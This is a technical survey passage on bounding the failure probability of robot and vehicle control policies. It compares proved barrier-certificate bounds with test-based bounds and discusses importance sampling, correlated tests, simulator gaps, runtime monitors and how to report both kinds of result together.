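Clubic reports that the fleet drove 50 million of its miles between the end of March and the end of June. At that pace, driving 8.8 billion miles would take about 44 years, or less if the fleet grows. The fleet's total also combines miles from several cities and successive versions of the driving software, so it measures an average over policies, some of which are no longer in use.

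### Importance sampling

A tester whose rollouts are mostly uneventful can try importance sampling, which draws starting conditions from a distribution that favours dangerous cases, then corrects the result for that bias. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) applies it to sets of starting conditions that a simplified model classifies as safe, checking each set in a more detailed simulator.

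Let $f(\theta)$ be the probability density of starting condition $\theta$ in the operating distribution, and $m(\theta)$ its density in the test. Each rollout gets the weight $w(\theta) = f(\theta)/m(\theta)$. If the test draws a dangerous condition ten times as often as it occurs in use, a violation there counts as a tenth of a violation. Write $\ell(\theta)$ for the outcome, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The expected weighted outcome is

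$$\int w(\theta)\,\ell(\theta)\,m(\theta)\,d\theta = \int \ell(\theta)\,f(\theta)\,d\theta = p,$$

so the average of the weighted outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability in use. The cancellation works only if $m$ is above zero wherever a violation can occur.

A weight can be very large where $m$ is much smaller than $f$, and one violation there would dominate the estimate. Dietrich and colleagues therefore use a "defensive mixture", drawing a share $s$ of the rollouts from a region where they expect failures and the rest from the operating distribution. This keeps every weight at or below $W = 1/(1-s)$.

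Weighted outcomes are no longer zeros and ones, so Clopper–Pearson does not apply. The paper uses the empirical Bernstein inequality, which takes account of the observed variance. With $\bar Z$ for the average weighted outcome and $\hat V$ for the sample variance, the upper bound is

$$u = \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{7W\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}.$$

If the test has no violations, the first two terms are zero and the third is at least $8.6/n$ at 95% confidence. This is looser than the $3/n$ from an ordinary clean test, so importance sampling with this inequality raises the break-even number.

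Without further knowledge, no inequality can push that number below the ordinary one. For example, if the proved bound is one in a million, the operating conditions can be divided into a million regions that are equally likely in use. Any test distribution gives at least one of these regions a probability of one in a million or less. A policy that always fails in that region and nowhere else has a failure rate of one in a million in use, but it would pass any test of fewer than about three million rollouts more than 5% of the time. A 95% bound that is valid for every policy therefore cannot fall below one in a million after such a test.

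A proof can move the break-even point by showing where the policy is safe. Suppose a certificate rules out violations except from a region reached in one rollout in 1,000. If the tester starts every rollout in that region, bounding the overall failure probability at one in a million takes 3,000 clean rollouts instead of three million.

Without such knowledge, importance sampling can still help when violations do occur and the proved bound is close to the true value. Consider again a policy with $p = 1\%$, and suppose that all its failures lie in a known region with an operating probability of 1.25%. With $s = 0.15$ and 95% confidence, a typical test needs roughly this many rollouts to beat the proof:

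| Proved bound | Ordinary test | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 550 | 1,300 |
| 1.1% | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| 1.01% | 2.7 million | 690,000 |

The last column leaves out the rollouts the tester uses to find the region. Dietrich and colleagues find it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome at untested points and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They test mostly near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, with some random points elsewhere, and then draw a simple shape around the predicted failures.

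The first experiment concerns a car that must brake behind another. The simplified model assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared and the detailed one only 3. This mismatch produced collisions in 0.845% of cases, all near the edge of the supposedly safe set. The importance-sampling bound approached the true value at a rate close to $1/n$, and the ordinary binomial bound at close to $1/\sqrt n$. The faster rate cannot last for any $s$ below 1, because the defensive rollouts keep the variance above zero and the square-root term in the bound eventually dominates.

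The second experiment is a simulated quadrotor with a 12-dimensional state, which has to stay within a range of heights. With a million rollouts, $s = 0.15$ and an error allowance of one in a million, the results were:

| | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Reference estimate from 100 million rollouts | 0.0137 |
| Importance-sampling bound | 0.0138 |
| Binomial bound | 0.0143 |

Importance sampling removed about five-sixths of the gap between the binomial bound and the reference value, but it lowered the bound itself by only 3.5%. This is slightly more than the formula predicts. Even if the targeted region had matched the failures perfectly, the two margin terms would add up to about 0.0002, giving a typical bound of 0.0139. For an engineer with a proved bound of 0.014, the reduction would decide whether the proof or testing gives the tighter bound. An engineer with a proved bound of 0.05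 would not need the precision of either testing method.

To compute the weights, a tester must know the operating distribution well enough to write down its density. This is easy in a simulator but hard for a robot that will work in unfamiliar kitchens. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV, a certification company that took part in the research, lists the choice of operating distribution and the realism of the simulator or test rig among the assumptions behind the bound.

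The main danger is that the search misses a failure mode. Suppose the tester finds a region that contributes 0.0001 to the failure probability, while an undiscovered problem elsewhere contributes 0.001. If every rollout starts in the known region, the estimate settles at 0.0001, one-eleventh of the true probability, and further testing there does not correct it.

A defensive mixture makes the error correctable, but revealing it may take many rollouts. With $s = 0.9$ and 1,000 rollouts, only about 100 come from the operating distribution, and 90% of such tests would not encounter the second problem. The Bernstein bound remains valid because its last term alone is 0.086. A tester who considers that figure too high to be useful, and instead reports the estimate with an ordinary standard error, would give a limit close to 0.0001. In the quadrotor experiment, the learned region missed some of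 the failures, and Dietrich and colleagues drew 85% of the rollouts from the operating distribution.

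## What each bound is worth when its assumptions fail

The break-even number compares two valid bounds. But a proof that assumes the wrong noise, or a test run under the wrong conditions, still produces a number that looks no different from a valid bound.

### A proof about the wrong system

For the one-dimensional system $x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + w_k$, the certificate $x^6$ proves a bound of 0.017 over 50 steps if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$. Only $\beta$ depends on the noise. It works out at about $33.9\,\sigma^6$, so a standard deviation 10% higher raises $\beta$ by 77%. An engineer who learned the true value could recompute the bound:

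| True standard deviation | $\beta$ | Recomputed bound | Actual failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.000034 | 0.017 | below $10^{-12}$ |
| 0.15 | 0.00039 | 0.035 | about $8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 0.20 | 0.0022 | 0.12 | about 0.0009 |
| 0.30 | 0.025 | 1.25 (vacuous) | about 0.17 |

The original claim that $p$ is at most 0.017 stays true until the standard deviation reaches about 0.24. The bound was loose enough to hold despite a large error in the noise, and a tighter certificate would have tolerated less error. The engineer could not have known from the proof that the bound would tolerate so much.

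The shape of the noise can also invalidate a bound. Suppose $w_k$ is zero in 99% of steps and otherwise jumps by +1 or −1 with equal chance. Its mean and standard deviation are still zero and 0.1, but a single jump in the direction the point is already displaced takes it out of the safe interval. At least 22% of rollouts now contain a violation, so the bound of 0.017 is far too low. The bound of 0.75 from the certificate $x^2$ still holds because its proof uses only the mean and variance of the noise.

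Errors in the dynamics have the same effect. If the motor delivers half the commanded action, the factor 0.5 becomes 0.775, $\beta$ rises sixfold and the bound becomes 0.026. In general, if the expected score rises by up to $e$ more per step than the proof allows, the bound over $N$ steps rises by $eN$. For continuous-time systems, *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) discusses how robust a safety guarantee is to a change in the strength of the noise.

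A rollout may also start in, or move into, states where the certificate was not checked. Starting at 0.7 instead of 0.5 raises $\eta$ to 0.118 and the bound to 0.12. A verifier's grid covers only a bounded region, and the expected score is unconstrained outside it. The usual protection is to count leaving the region as a violation, so that the bound covers both leaving and the original violation.

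A proof in discrete time covers only the system's state at each time step. In the example with unsafe states between 1.6 and 1.9, the system was almost perfectly safe because it jumped from 2.3 to about 1.15 in one step. A physical object moving continuously between those positions would pass through the unsafe states every time. Random motion causes a milder version of the problem. For Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk, the chance of crossing a line at some moment during a period is exactly twice the chance of being beyond it at the end.

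Rounding is often less serious. If the controller in the one-dimensional example rounds its actions to 256 levels, the position shifts by at most 0.002 per step, and the bound rises from 0.0173 to about 0.0174. Rounding inside the proof is a separate risk, because a numerical solver can accept a certificate that narrowly fails one of its conditions. For this reason, *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) rechecked two of its polynomial certificates in exact arithmetic.

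### When the theorem itself is false

A safety guarantee can also fail because its mathematics is wrong, even if the model is right. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) presented a theorem about systems that move continuously under random noise. The theorem uses a function $h$ that is positive at safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. According to the theorem, a controller that always keeps the expected rate of change of $h$ at or above $-h$ will keep the system safe forever with probability 1.

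*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem with Brownian motion on a line. Let the safe states be the positive numbers and zero, and let $h(x) = x$. The expected rate of change of $x$ is zero, which is at least $-x$ for every safe $x$, so the theorem's condition holds. The theorem therefore bounds the probability of failure at 0, but Brownian motion that starts at 1 has a 32% chance of going negative within one unit of time and a 92% chance within 100, and it is certain to go negative eventually.

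The original proof divides time at the moments when $h$ crosses a chosen level, and argues by induction from each interval to the next. This works only if the intervals cover all of time. Once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any interval starting at that moment, however short. All the crossing times in the proof therefore coincide, and the induction never gets past that moment.

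By the time of the refutation, five later papers had used the guarantee. The same induction also appears in the proof of a companion theorem about functions that grow without limit near the edge of the safe set. So and colleagues could neither repair that argument nor find a counterexample, so they proved the companion theorem by another method. From it they derive a corrected condition for $h$:

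$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{h} \ge -h^2\,\alpha(h).$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected rate of change of $h$, $\sigma$ is the strength of its noise, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Near the edge, the controller must push the system back with a force of about $\sigma^2/h$. With $\sigma = 1$, that force is 100 at $h = 0.01$ and 1,000 at $h = 0.001$. If the force grows only like $1/\sqrt h$, the system reaches the edge with positive probability, even though the force has no upper limit. Motors have a maximum force, so a robot whose noise persists at the edge cannot meet the condition, and its designers must use a bound over a finite time instead.

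Such mistakes are one reason for an assessor to keep the weight $q$ on a proof's assumptions below 1, even when the model is excellent.

### Rollouts that depend on one another

Tests have their own assumptions, and independence is the easiest to break. Suppose a team runs 500 rollouts over 50 days, ten a day. The floor, the battery and the light are similar within each day, so if one rollout fails, others that day are more likely to fail. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. For groups of size $m$ whose outcomes have correlation $\rho$, they divide the number of observations by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. If none of the 500 rollouts contains a violation, the 95% bounds are:

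| Correlation within a day | Equivalent independent rollouts | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.60% |
| 0.1 | 263 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 91 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the 500 rollouts carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. The design effect is only an approximation here, because it corrects the variance of an average and not the probability of a test with no failures. The approximation is reasonably close in a simple model where a few days are bad and half of the rollouts on a bad day fail, which gives an exact bound of about 2.9%.

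A tester who does not know how correlated the rollouts are can treat each day as one trial, which only requires the days to be independent of each other. After fifty days without a violation, the upper bound on the share of days with a violation is 5.8%. The failure rate per rollout cannot exceed that share, so the same bound applies to it.

More failure-free tests can lower an assessor's worst-case confidence if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model with two unknowns, the overall failure probability and the probability that one failure follows another. In one example, the assessor starts out 75% confident that the failure probability is at most $10^{-5}$ and uses the tests to assess whether it is at most $10^{-4}$. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent,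 each failure-free test raises the worst-case confidence in the $10^{-4}$ bound. If the assessor gives some probability to positive correlation, that confidence rises at first but eventually falls as failure-free tests accumulate.

This happens because a very long clean record may mean that the software is reliable, or that it is unreliable but its successes come in long runs. The test cases may all be easy, for instance, or the program that checks the results may be missing failures. Even software with a failure probability of $10^{-5}$ would eventually fail in independent tests, so an extremely long clean record favours the second explanation. An isolated failure can therefore eventually help the assessor, because it is evidence that outcomes do not just repeat.

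The decline does not occur if the software might have no faults. Salako and Zhao show that the confidence then levels off at $\theta/(\theta + (1-t)\phi)$, where $\theta$ is the prior probability of no faults, $\phi$ is the prior probability of positive correlation, and $t$ is the claimed limit. With $\theta = 0.7$ and $\phi = 0.1$, the confidence never exceeds about 87.5%. A learned policy that acts on noisy sensors is unlikely to be faultless, so its assessor should expect the decline.

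### Different conditions and a different policy

A bound from tests carries over to other conditions only if the tester knows how much those conditions differ from the tests. If no condition is more than $r$ times as common in use as in the tests, the failure probability in use is at most $r$ times the one in the tests. For example, if a delivery robot makes 40% of its runs at night but only 5% of the test rollouts took place at night, $r$ is 8, and the bound from 500 rollouts without a failure rises from 0.6% to 4.8%. For conditions that the tests left out entirely, the tester has to assume that every run fails. If 2% of the robot's runs take place in snow and none of the tests did, snow could add as much as two percentage points to the failure probability.

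The old count does not apply to a retrained policy, but sometimes part of the evidence can be reused. If both policies are deterministic, the engineer can feed the logged observations from the test to the new policy. Any rollout in which the new policy chooses exactly the same actions throughout would have gone the same way. If all 500 rollouts were clean and the policies agreed throughout, the new policy also has a 95% bound of 0.6%. This works for a patch that changes a rare decision, but rarely after retraining a network with continuous outputs, because nearly every action changes slightly.

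### A simulator unlike the world

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, derive bounds from simulated rollouts and work out what happens to them when the simulator is wrong. Their basic results assume that the simulator reproduces the real system's randomness exactly, which they acknowledge never holds in practice. They then suppose that the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by up to $\alpha$, and calculate how often the bound can be too low. Here is their formula applied to a policy that fails in 5% of simulated rollouts, with a nominal 95% bound:

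| Real failure probability | Error rate with 100 simulated rollouts | Error rate with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 4% |
| 7% | 12% | 83% |
| 10% | 44% | practically 100% |

When simulation differs from reality, more simulated rollouts make the bound wrong more often, because it converges on the policy's performance in simulation rather than its real performance. With 100 rollouts, the bound is loose enough to cover a small gap between the two by accident. Vincent and colleagues do not recommend choosing a looser method for this reason. They restore the stated confidence by including the gap in the calculation. For failure probabilities, this means adding the gap, $\alpha$, to the ordinary bound. After 500 simulated rollouts without a failure and with $\alpha = 1\%$, the bound is 1.6%, and more simulation cannot bring it below 1%.

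The correction was tested on a simulated four-legged robot by changing the spread of its starting states, with values of $\alpha$ up to 0.15. Whenever the actual gap was no larger than $\alpha$, the corrected bound held at least as often as it should. The "real" system was another simulation, so the experiment does not show how large $\alpha$ must be for a physical robot.

Vincent and colleagues suggest choosing $\alpha$ from past experience or by comparing simulated rollouts with real ones. The comparison helps little if the policy never fails in simulation, because the gap between the simulated and real failure probabilities then equals the real failure probability. Showing that this gap is at most 1% takes 299 real rollouts without a failure, which already give a 1% bound without the simulator. Evidence about the gap from earlier policies on the same robot could reduce the number of real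 tests needed, but only if the gap is similar for the new policy.

### Violations that the log misses

If a detector catches a share $s$ of violations, the count of detected violations bounds $sp$, so the tester has to divide that bound by $s$ to bound $p$. After 500 rollouts with no detected violation, the bound is 0.75% instead of 0.6% if the detector catches 80% of violations. The correction is small, but it requires evidence for $s$. If the detector cannot detect one kind of violation, the test gives no limit on how often that kind occurs.

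It can be hard to decide whether a safety monitor that can intervene has made a mistake. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the car needed to brake. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked, and the answer depends on their model of the other road users. Missing labels for the type of failure can make an assessor overconfident after a failure, but they make no difference while the log contains no failures.

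In Salako and Muhammad's example, the monitor makes about $9 \times 10^{11}$ correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who has a separate floor for each type of error, and knows which type occurred, needs about $10^{13}$ more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. If the log does not record the type and the assessor just counts one failure, the calculated number is only about a thousandth of that. To correct this, the assessor can repeat the calculation for every combination of types that fits the log and report the lowest confidence. With two unlabelled errors there are three combinations: two false alarms, two missed hazards, or one of each. This handles missing labels, but their model does not include wrong ones.

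### Using field data to test a proof

Waiting for violations is a slow way to discover that a proof's assumptions are wrong. If the noise in the one-dimensional example has a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.1, a violation occurs about once in 1,100 rollouts. But the noise at each step can be calculated as $x_{k+1} - 0.5x_k$, and the 50 values from a single rollout estimate the standard deviation to within about 10%, which is accurate enough to show that 0.1 is wrong.

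Giacobbe and colleagues test something closer to what the proof needs. A certificate can survive many changes to the noise, as long as its expected value never rises by more than the proof allows. Their monitor watches the running system and raises an alarm when the record becomes too unlikely under that condition. It works in four steps:

1. **Score.** After each step, the monitor takes the change in the certificate and subtracts the allowed change. It divides the result by a number fixed beforehand, chosen so that the score $W$ can never fall below −1. If the condition holds, the expected score is zero or less.
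2. **Bet.** Before seeing the next score, the monitor chooses a stake $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, using past scores only.
3. **Wealth.** It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by $1 + \lambda W$ after each step. While the condition holds, no way of choosing the stakes can make wealth grow on average, so wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale.
4. **Alarm.** It raises an alarm when wealth reaches $1/\delta$. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever doing so while the condition holds is at most $\delta$. For $\delta = 5\%$, the threshold is 20.

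The paper's running example is a robot that starts 10 units from its target and stops within 1 unit of it. Each step moves it 0.01 forwards with probability 3/4 or 0.01 backwards with probability 1/4, so it gains 0.005 on average. The certificate is the distance to the target, which the proof requires to fall by at least 0.005 per step in expectation. Each step's score is the change in distance plus 0.005, divided by 0.02, which gives 3/4 for a backward step and −1/4 for a forward step. On level ground, the average score is zero.

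In this example, the model leaves out a hill between distances 7 and 3. On the steepest part, the robot slips half of the time, so it makes no progress on average. With a stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so three slips in four steps turn a wealth of 1 into 2.27. At the slip rate on the steepest part, wealth would reach the threshold of 20 in about 32 steps on average.

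The monitor has to set its own stake. If it bet 0.5 from the start, it would have about four millionths of its wealth left after the 600 or so steps of level ground before the hill. It therefore bets nothing while past scores average zero or less, and reserves some wealth to open new accounts later. It can also give more weight to recent scores or to scores from nearby states. In the hill experiments, the median delay after the robot reached the hill was roughly 440 to 670 steps, depending on the weighting. Crossing the same distance on level ground takes about 800 steps.

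An alarm on the hill does not mean the robot is in danger. On the gentlest hill tested, the robot still gains 0.00375 per step at the steepest point and reaches its target, but later than the original certificate implies.

### Detection rates and silent monitors

Giacobbe and colleagues also ran 50 rollouts in each of many disturbed settings. The table gives the number of rollouts with an alarm for two ways of weighting past scores. The first two systems are a heated building and a pair of connected water tanks, and the last is a standard linear controller:

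| Disturbance | Steps where the condition fails | Equal weights | More weight to nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% less heating | 25% | 0 | 50 |
| Building, 12% less heating | 38% | 0 | 50 |
| Tanks, random inflow in 35% of steps | 5.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, random inflow in 45% of steps | 11% | 0 | 34 |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 16 |
| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 | 50 |

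In the building, the condition fails only at some temperatures, and the average score over the whole rollout is still negative. A monitor that weights all past scores equally therefore does not bet. A monitor that gives more weight to scores from nearby states identifies where the scores are positive and bets there. Across 18 disturbed settings of these three systems, this second monitor raised an alarm in 84% of rollouts, compared with 30% for the equally weighted one.

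The team also tested the monitor on 16 neural controllers and certificates from Badings and colleagues. They disturbed the controlled systems and slowed the motion to a twentieth of its original speed to get longer rollouts. The monitor detected a rise in the certificate's expected value in 43% of rollouts with nearby weighting and 11% with equal weighting.

A silent monitor is therefore weak evidence that the proof still applies. The threshold limits false alarms but not missed ones. The linear controller with 5% less feedback broke the condition at every step, and most of its rollouts ended without an alarm. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that a suitable fixed stake detects a persistent average score of $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\gamma$ within

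$$N = \frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta\gamma}$$

steps, if all the money is on that stake and no score exceeds 1. With $\delta$ and $\gamma$ at 5%, that is about 4,800 steps for an average score of 0.1 and 480,000 for 0.01. The rollouts of these three systems lasted at most 32,768 steps. The formula is only a sufficient number, and many alarms come sooner, but small errors clearly take a long time to detect.

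A monitor also cannot test the condition in places the robot has not visited. If a warehouse robot has never entered one aisle, its certificate may be invalid there without the monitor raising an alarm. In continuous time, the method also assumes that the process stops when it leaves the region the certificate covers. A robot that crosses an unsafe strip and returns between two observations breaks that assumption without being detected.

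The monitor also checks only whether a theorem's condition holds, not whether the theorem is true. In the Brownian counterexample of So and colleagues, the condition holds while the state is safe, so this kind of monitor has nothing to detect before the violation.

Large fleets need a stricter threshold. If 1,000 robots each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the operator could see 50 alarms with nothing wrong. Dividing the 5% among the robots raises each robot's threshold from 20 to 20,000. If wealth grows at a steady percentage rate, it takes about 3.3 times as long to reach the higher threshold.

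### Recovering a guarantee after a local change

When conditions change in a known place, an operator can often keep part of the proof. In *VeRecycle*, Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025) consider a robot in a nine-room warehouse. A reach-avoid certificate proves that, with probability at least 0.88, the robot gets from room 4 to room 5 without touching a wall. Then someone spills water in room 2. The robot does not need to go there, but noise might push it in, and nobody knows how it would move on the wet floor.

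The certificate is at most 1 at the start and at least $1/(1-0.88) = 8.3$ at the walls. Let $m$ be its lowest value anywhere in room 2. Outside that room the dynamics are the same as before, so Ville's inequality still limits the chance of entering it to $1/m$. If we count any entry into room 2 as a failure, the new guarantee is

$$\rho' = \min\left(\rho,\; 1-\frac{1}{m}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the old one. In the example $m$ is about 3.3, so the guaranteed success probability falls from 0.88 to 0.70. Lutz and colleagues prove that this is the best guarantee the old certificate can give without any knowledge of the new dynamics. If $m$ is below 1, it gives none.

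The calculation needs only the certificate's lowest value in the changed region, or a safe underestimate of it. Proving a new certificate, with the changed room treated as unsafe, took an average of 15 minutes, and VeRecycle needed about a thousandth of the computation. For a robot that chains several policies together to cross the whole warehouse, the average guarantee over seven possible changes was 0.38 with VeRecycle and 0.20 with new certificates. Refining the old certificates gave a slightly better guarantee of 0.42 but took much longer.

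The chained policies also let the robot change route. After a spill in room 2, the guarantee for the original route through that room dropped to zero. VeRecycle recalculated the guarantee for each leg, and a standard shortest-path search found another route with a guarantee of 0.33. The robot could still fail on two out of three trips, but the guarantee holds however it behaves on the wet floor.

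The method depends on knowing where the change is. If the water has also spread under the door into room 5, the dynamics there no longer match those in the proof, and the recovered figure is as unreliable as the original.

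## How to report a proved bound and a test result together

Readers can judge whether a bound's assumptions still hold only if those assumptions are written down. To compare a proved bound with a test result, they also need to know that both numbers limit the same violation event, over the same horizon, from the same starting conditions and in the same unit, such as per rollout or per hour.

The two results rarely use exactly the same definition of a violation, but a mismatch does little harm if the authors state it and say which definition is broader. If every violation under one definition is also a violation under another, a bound on the second also holds for the first, but a bound on the first may not hold for the second. For example, a test-based bound for 100 steps also holds for the first 50, and a proved bound on the chance that a robot comes within 10 cm of a wall also holds for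 the chance that it touches the wall.

### What to state about each

For a proof, the minimum is:

- the equations of motion and the noise distribution, with the source of every estimated number
- the starting states, the wider region in which the certificate's conditions hold, and the treatment of rollouts that leave it
- the bound, its horizon, and whether it applies to the worst start or to an average
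- how the engineers checked the certificate, including how they handled rounding
- the confidence level of every step that relied on samples, such as an estimate of the noise

For a test, it is:

- the number of violations $k$ and the number of rollouts $n$, not just the rate
- the interval method, its level, whether it is one-sided, and the prior if it is Bayesian
- how the testers drew starting states and surroundings
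- the stopping rule
- how many policies, saved versions and event definitions the team tried
- the software version

Published work often omits even the counts. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites, found inadequate reporting of trial numbers, initial conditions, success criteria, uncertainty and failure modes. RoboArena, an evaluation described in another survey, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), included thousands of rollouts at seven institutions but reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

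The interval method matters most when violations are rare. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of how robot policies encode actions, uses the bootstrap, which redraws the observed outcomes at random 10,000 times to measure their spread. This is reasonable for middling success rates, but after a test without violations, every redraw also has none, so the upper limit on $p$ would be zero. The paper is a better example in other respects. It states that the team chose saved versions of the policy by their accuracy on validation data instead of their rollout results, and it distinguishes the random seeds for starting conditions from those for training.

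The testers also have to say what $n$ counts. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, each job in a run starts from the state the previous job left behind, so the paper recommends treating the run as the statistical unit or allowing for the dependence between jobs. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* counts objects. If a robot handles ten objects 40 times each without a violation, the 95% upper limit on the share of objects that cause violations is 26%, even though there were 400 rollouts.

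A software version should identify at least the network's weights, the control rate, and how many past observations the policy receives. *Physical AI* points out that changing either of the last two changes the system under evaluation.

### A certified event that includes timeouts

The definition of the event can matter more than all of this. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) reports a bound that rests on both a theorem and a test. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise, measures how often an event occurs, and uses a theorem to bound how much that frequency can change when the centre of the noise shifts.

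They trained three controllers for 10 million steps each with PPO-Lagrangian, on a simulated task in which a point robot must reach a goal and is penalised for unsafe behaviour. At each step, the program draws either one noisy action or four correlated ones around the controller's choice and executes the first that passes a simple check. If none passes, it uses a fixed fallback action. They ran one rollout from each of 256 fixed starts for each controller and setting.

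The certified event is that the robot incurs no cost until it first reaches the goal or has taken 500 steps. A robot that wanders harmlessly until time runs out therefore counts as a success:

| Controller | Actions drawn | Runs without cost, of 256 | Reached the goal | Timed out | Upper bound on $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 211 | 78 | 133 | 34.3% |
| 1 | 4 | 210 | 85 | 125 | 34.7% |
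| 2 | 1 | 187 | 60 | 127 | 44.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 189 | 59 | 130 | 43.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 205 | 107 | 98 | 36.7% |
| 3 | 4 | 207 | 106 | 101 | 35.9% |

All six bounds hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence, for any noise shifts whose combined size over the rollout is at most 0.02. In the first row, the observed violation rate is 17.6%. Hoeffding's inequality adds 13.0 percentage points for sampling error, and the smoothing theorem adds 3.7 points for the shifts.

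Over all six settings, 79% of runs had no cost, but only 32% reached the goal with no cost. Timeouts make up 59% of the certified successes, although for the third controller slightly more of these runs reached the goal than timed out. Counting every run with no cost as a success is sensible for bounding safety violations, but it would badly mislead a reader who took "success" to mean completing the task.

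Khilji and colleagues disclose that an earlier study of theirs used the stricter event, reaching the goal before any cost, and could not certify a probability of 0.5. They then used a 16-start pilot to help choose the new event, and fixed the final 256 starts before evaluating them. The confidence level still holds because those 256 starts played no part in choosing the event. They also state that the result does not cover what happens after the robot reaches the goal, disturbed observations, or other distributions of starting states.

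### A model report

In an invented example, a learned policy keeps a warehouse robot in the middle of an aisle. The report on it includes a proved bound of 5% and a test result of 1 violation in 400 rollouts.

**Aisle-keeping policy, version 2.3, at 10 control steps per second**

*If the slip model below is right, at most 5% of ten-second runs bring the robot within 5 cm of a shelf, from any start in the stated region. This happened once in 400 physical runs from random starts, which limits the average failure probability to 1.2% with 95% confidence.*

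| | Proof | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Within 5 cm of a shelf at one or more control steps | Same |
| Horizon and unit | One rollout of 100 steps (10 seconds) | Same |
| Starting region | Up to 10 cm from the centre line, heading within 3° | Same |
| Start covered | Worst | Average, with starts drawn uniformly by computer |
| Result | Barrier certificate with $\eta = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.0003$ | 1 violation in 400 rollouts |
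| Bound on $p$ | 5% | 1.18% (Clopper–Pearson, one-sided, 95%) |
| Conditions | Dry, level floor; independent Gaussian sideways slip with standard deviation up to 4 mm per step | Physical robot, one aisle, dry floor |
| Sampled inputs | 1,000 recorded slips; estimated standard deviation 3.7 mm, with a 99% upper limit of 3.9 mm | None besides the rollouts |
| Checking | Grid verifier over the whole aisle, with constants rechecked in exact arithmetic; leaving the grid counts as a violation | Position log, compared with video for every rollout |
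| Model's own failure rate | 31 in 10,000 simulated rollouts from random starts | Not applicable |
| Independence | Assumed for slips at different steps | 100 sessions of four rollouts; 1 session with a violation, which gives a bound of 4.7% if only sessions are independent |
| Stopping and selection | One certificate for the final policy | 400 rollouts fixed in advance; version chosen from six in simulation, and no other version tested on the robot |
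| Details of violations | Not applicable | Run 212 began 9 cm left of centre and drifted left for four seconds; the largest slip in any run was 16 mm |

Each of the following summaries starts from the same facts and gets something wrong.

A correct report of the two results is that testing gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the average failure probability, at 95% confidence, and the proof gives an upper bound of 5% on the failure probability from the worst start. It would be incorrect to write that "testing showed a failure rate of 0.25%, twenty times better than the proved bound", because 0.25% is the observed rate, not an upper bound, and it is an average over starts, while the proved bound is for the worst start.

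A test result averaged over random starting positions should be reported that way: "With 95% confidence, the policy fails in at most 1.2% of runs, averaged over random starting positions." Writing "from any starting position" instead is an easy mistake, because it combines the test's number with the proof's coverage. The average could be 1.2% even if the policy had a 5% failure probability from almost a quarter of the starting region and zero elsewhere.

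A writer could report that the proof allows up to 5% of ten-second runs to contain a violation, and that the test count does not contradict this bound. This is more accurate than "The policy is provably 95% safe, and 400 real-world tests confirmed the proof." The 95% applies to ten seconds of driving, so a robot that makes 200 such runs a day could average ten violations a day without exceeding the proved bound. A low violation count also cannot confirm the proof's slip model, because the policy may be safe for reasons unrelated to the proof.

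### When the tests exceed the proved bound

Suppose that 24 of the 400 rollouts had contained a violation. The observed rate of 6% is above the proved bound, but chance could explain it. If $p$ were exactly 5%, the probability of $k$ or more violations would be

$$\Pr[K \ge k] = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}b^i(1-b)^{n-i},$$

with $n = 400$ and $b = 0.05$. A smaller $p$ makes a high count even less likely, so this is the most favourable case for the proof.

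| Violations in 400 | Observed rate | Chance of at least that many if $p = 5\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6% | 21% |
| 28 | 7% | 4.8% |
| 32 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 40 | 10% | 0.003% |

With a 5% threshold fixed before the test, 28 or more violations indicate a conflict between the proved bound and the test result. The testers need not have drawn their starts at random, because the proof covers every start in its region. Clustered violations do not remove the conflict either, because if the slips are independent with the stated distribution, one rollout's outcome cannot make another's more likely.

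Before concluding that the slip model is wrong, the engineers should check that the two events match. Some test rollouts may have begun outside the starting region or run for longer than 100 steps, or the position sensor may have reported violations that never happened. If the events do match, the remaining possible causes are errors in the model, errors in the proof, and the 1,000 recorded slips, which may have been unrepresentative.

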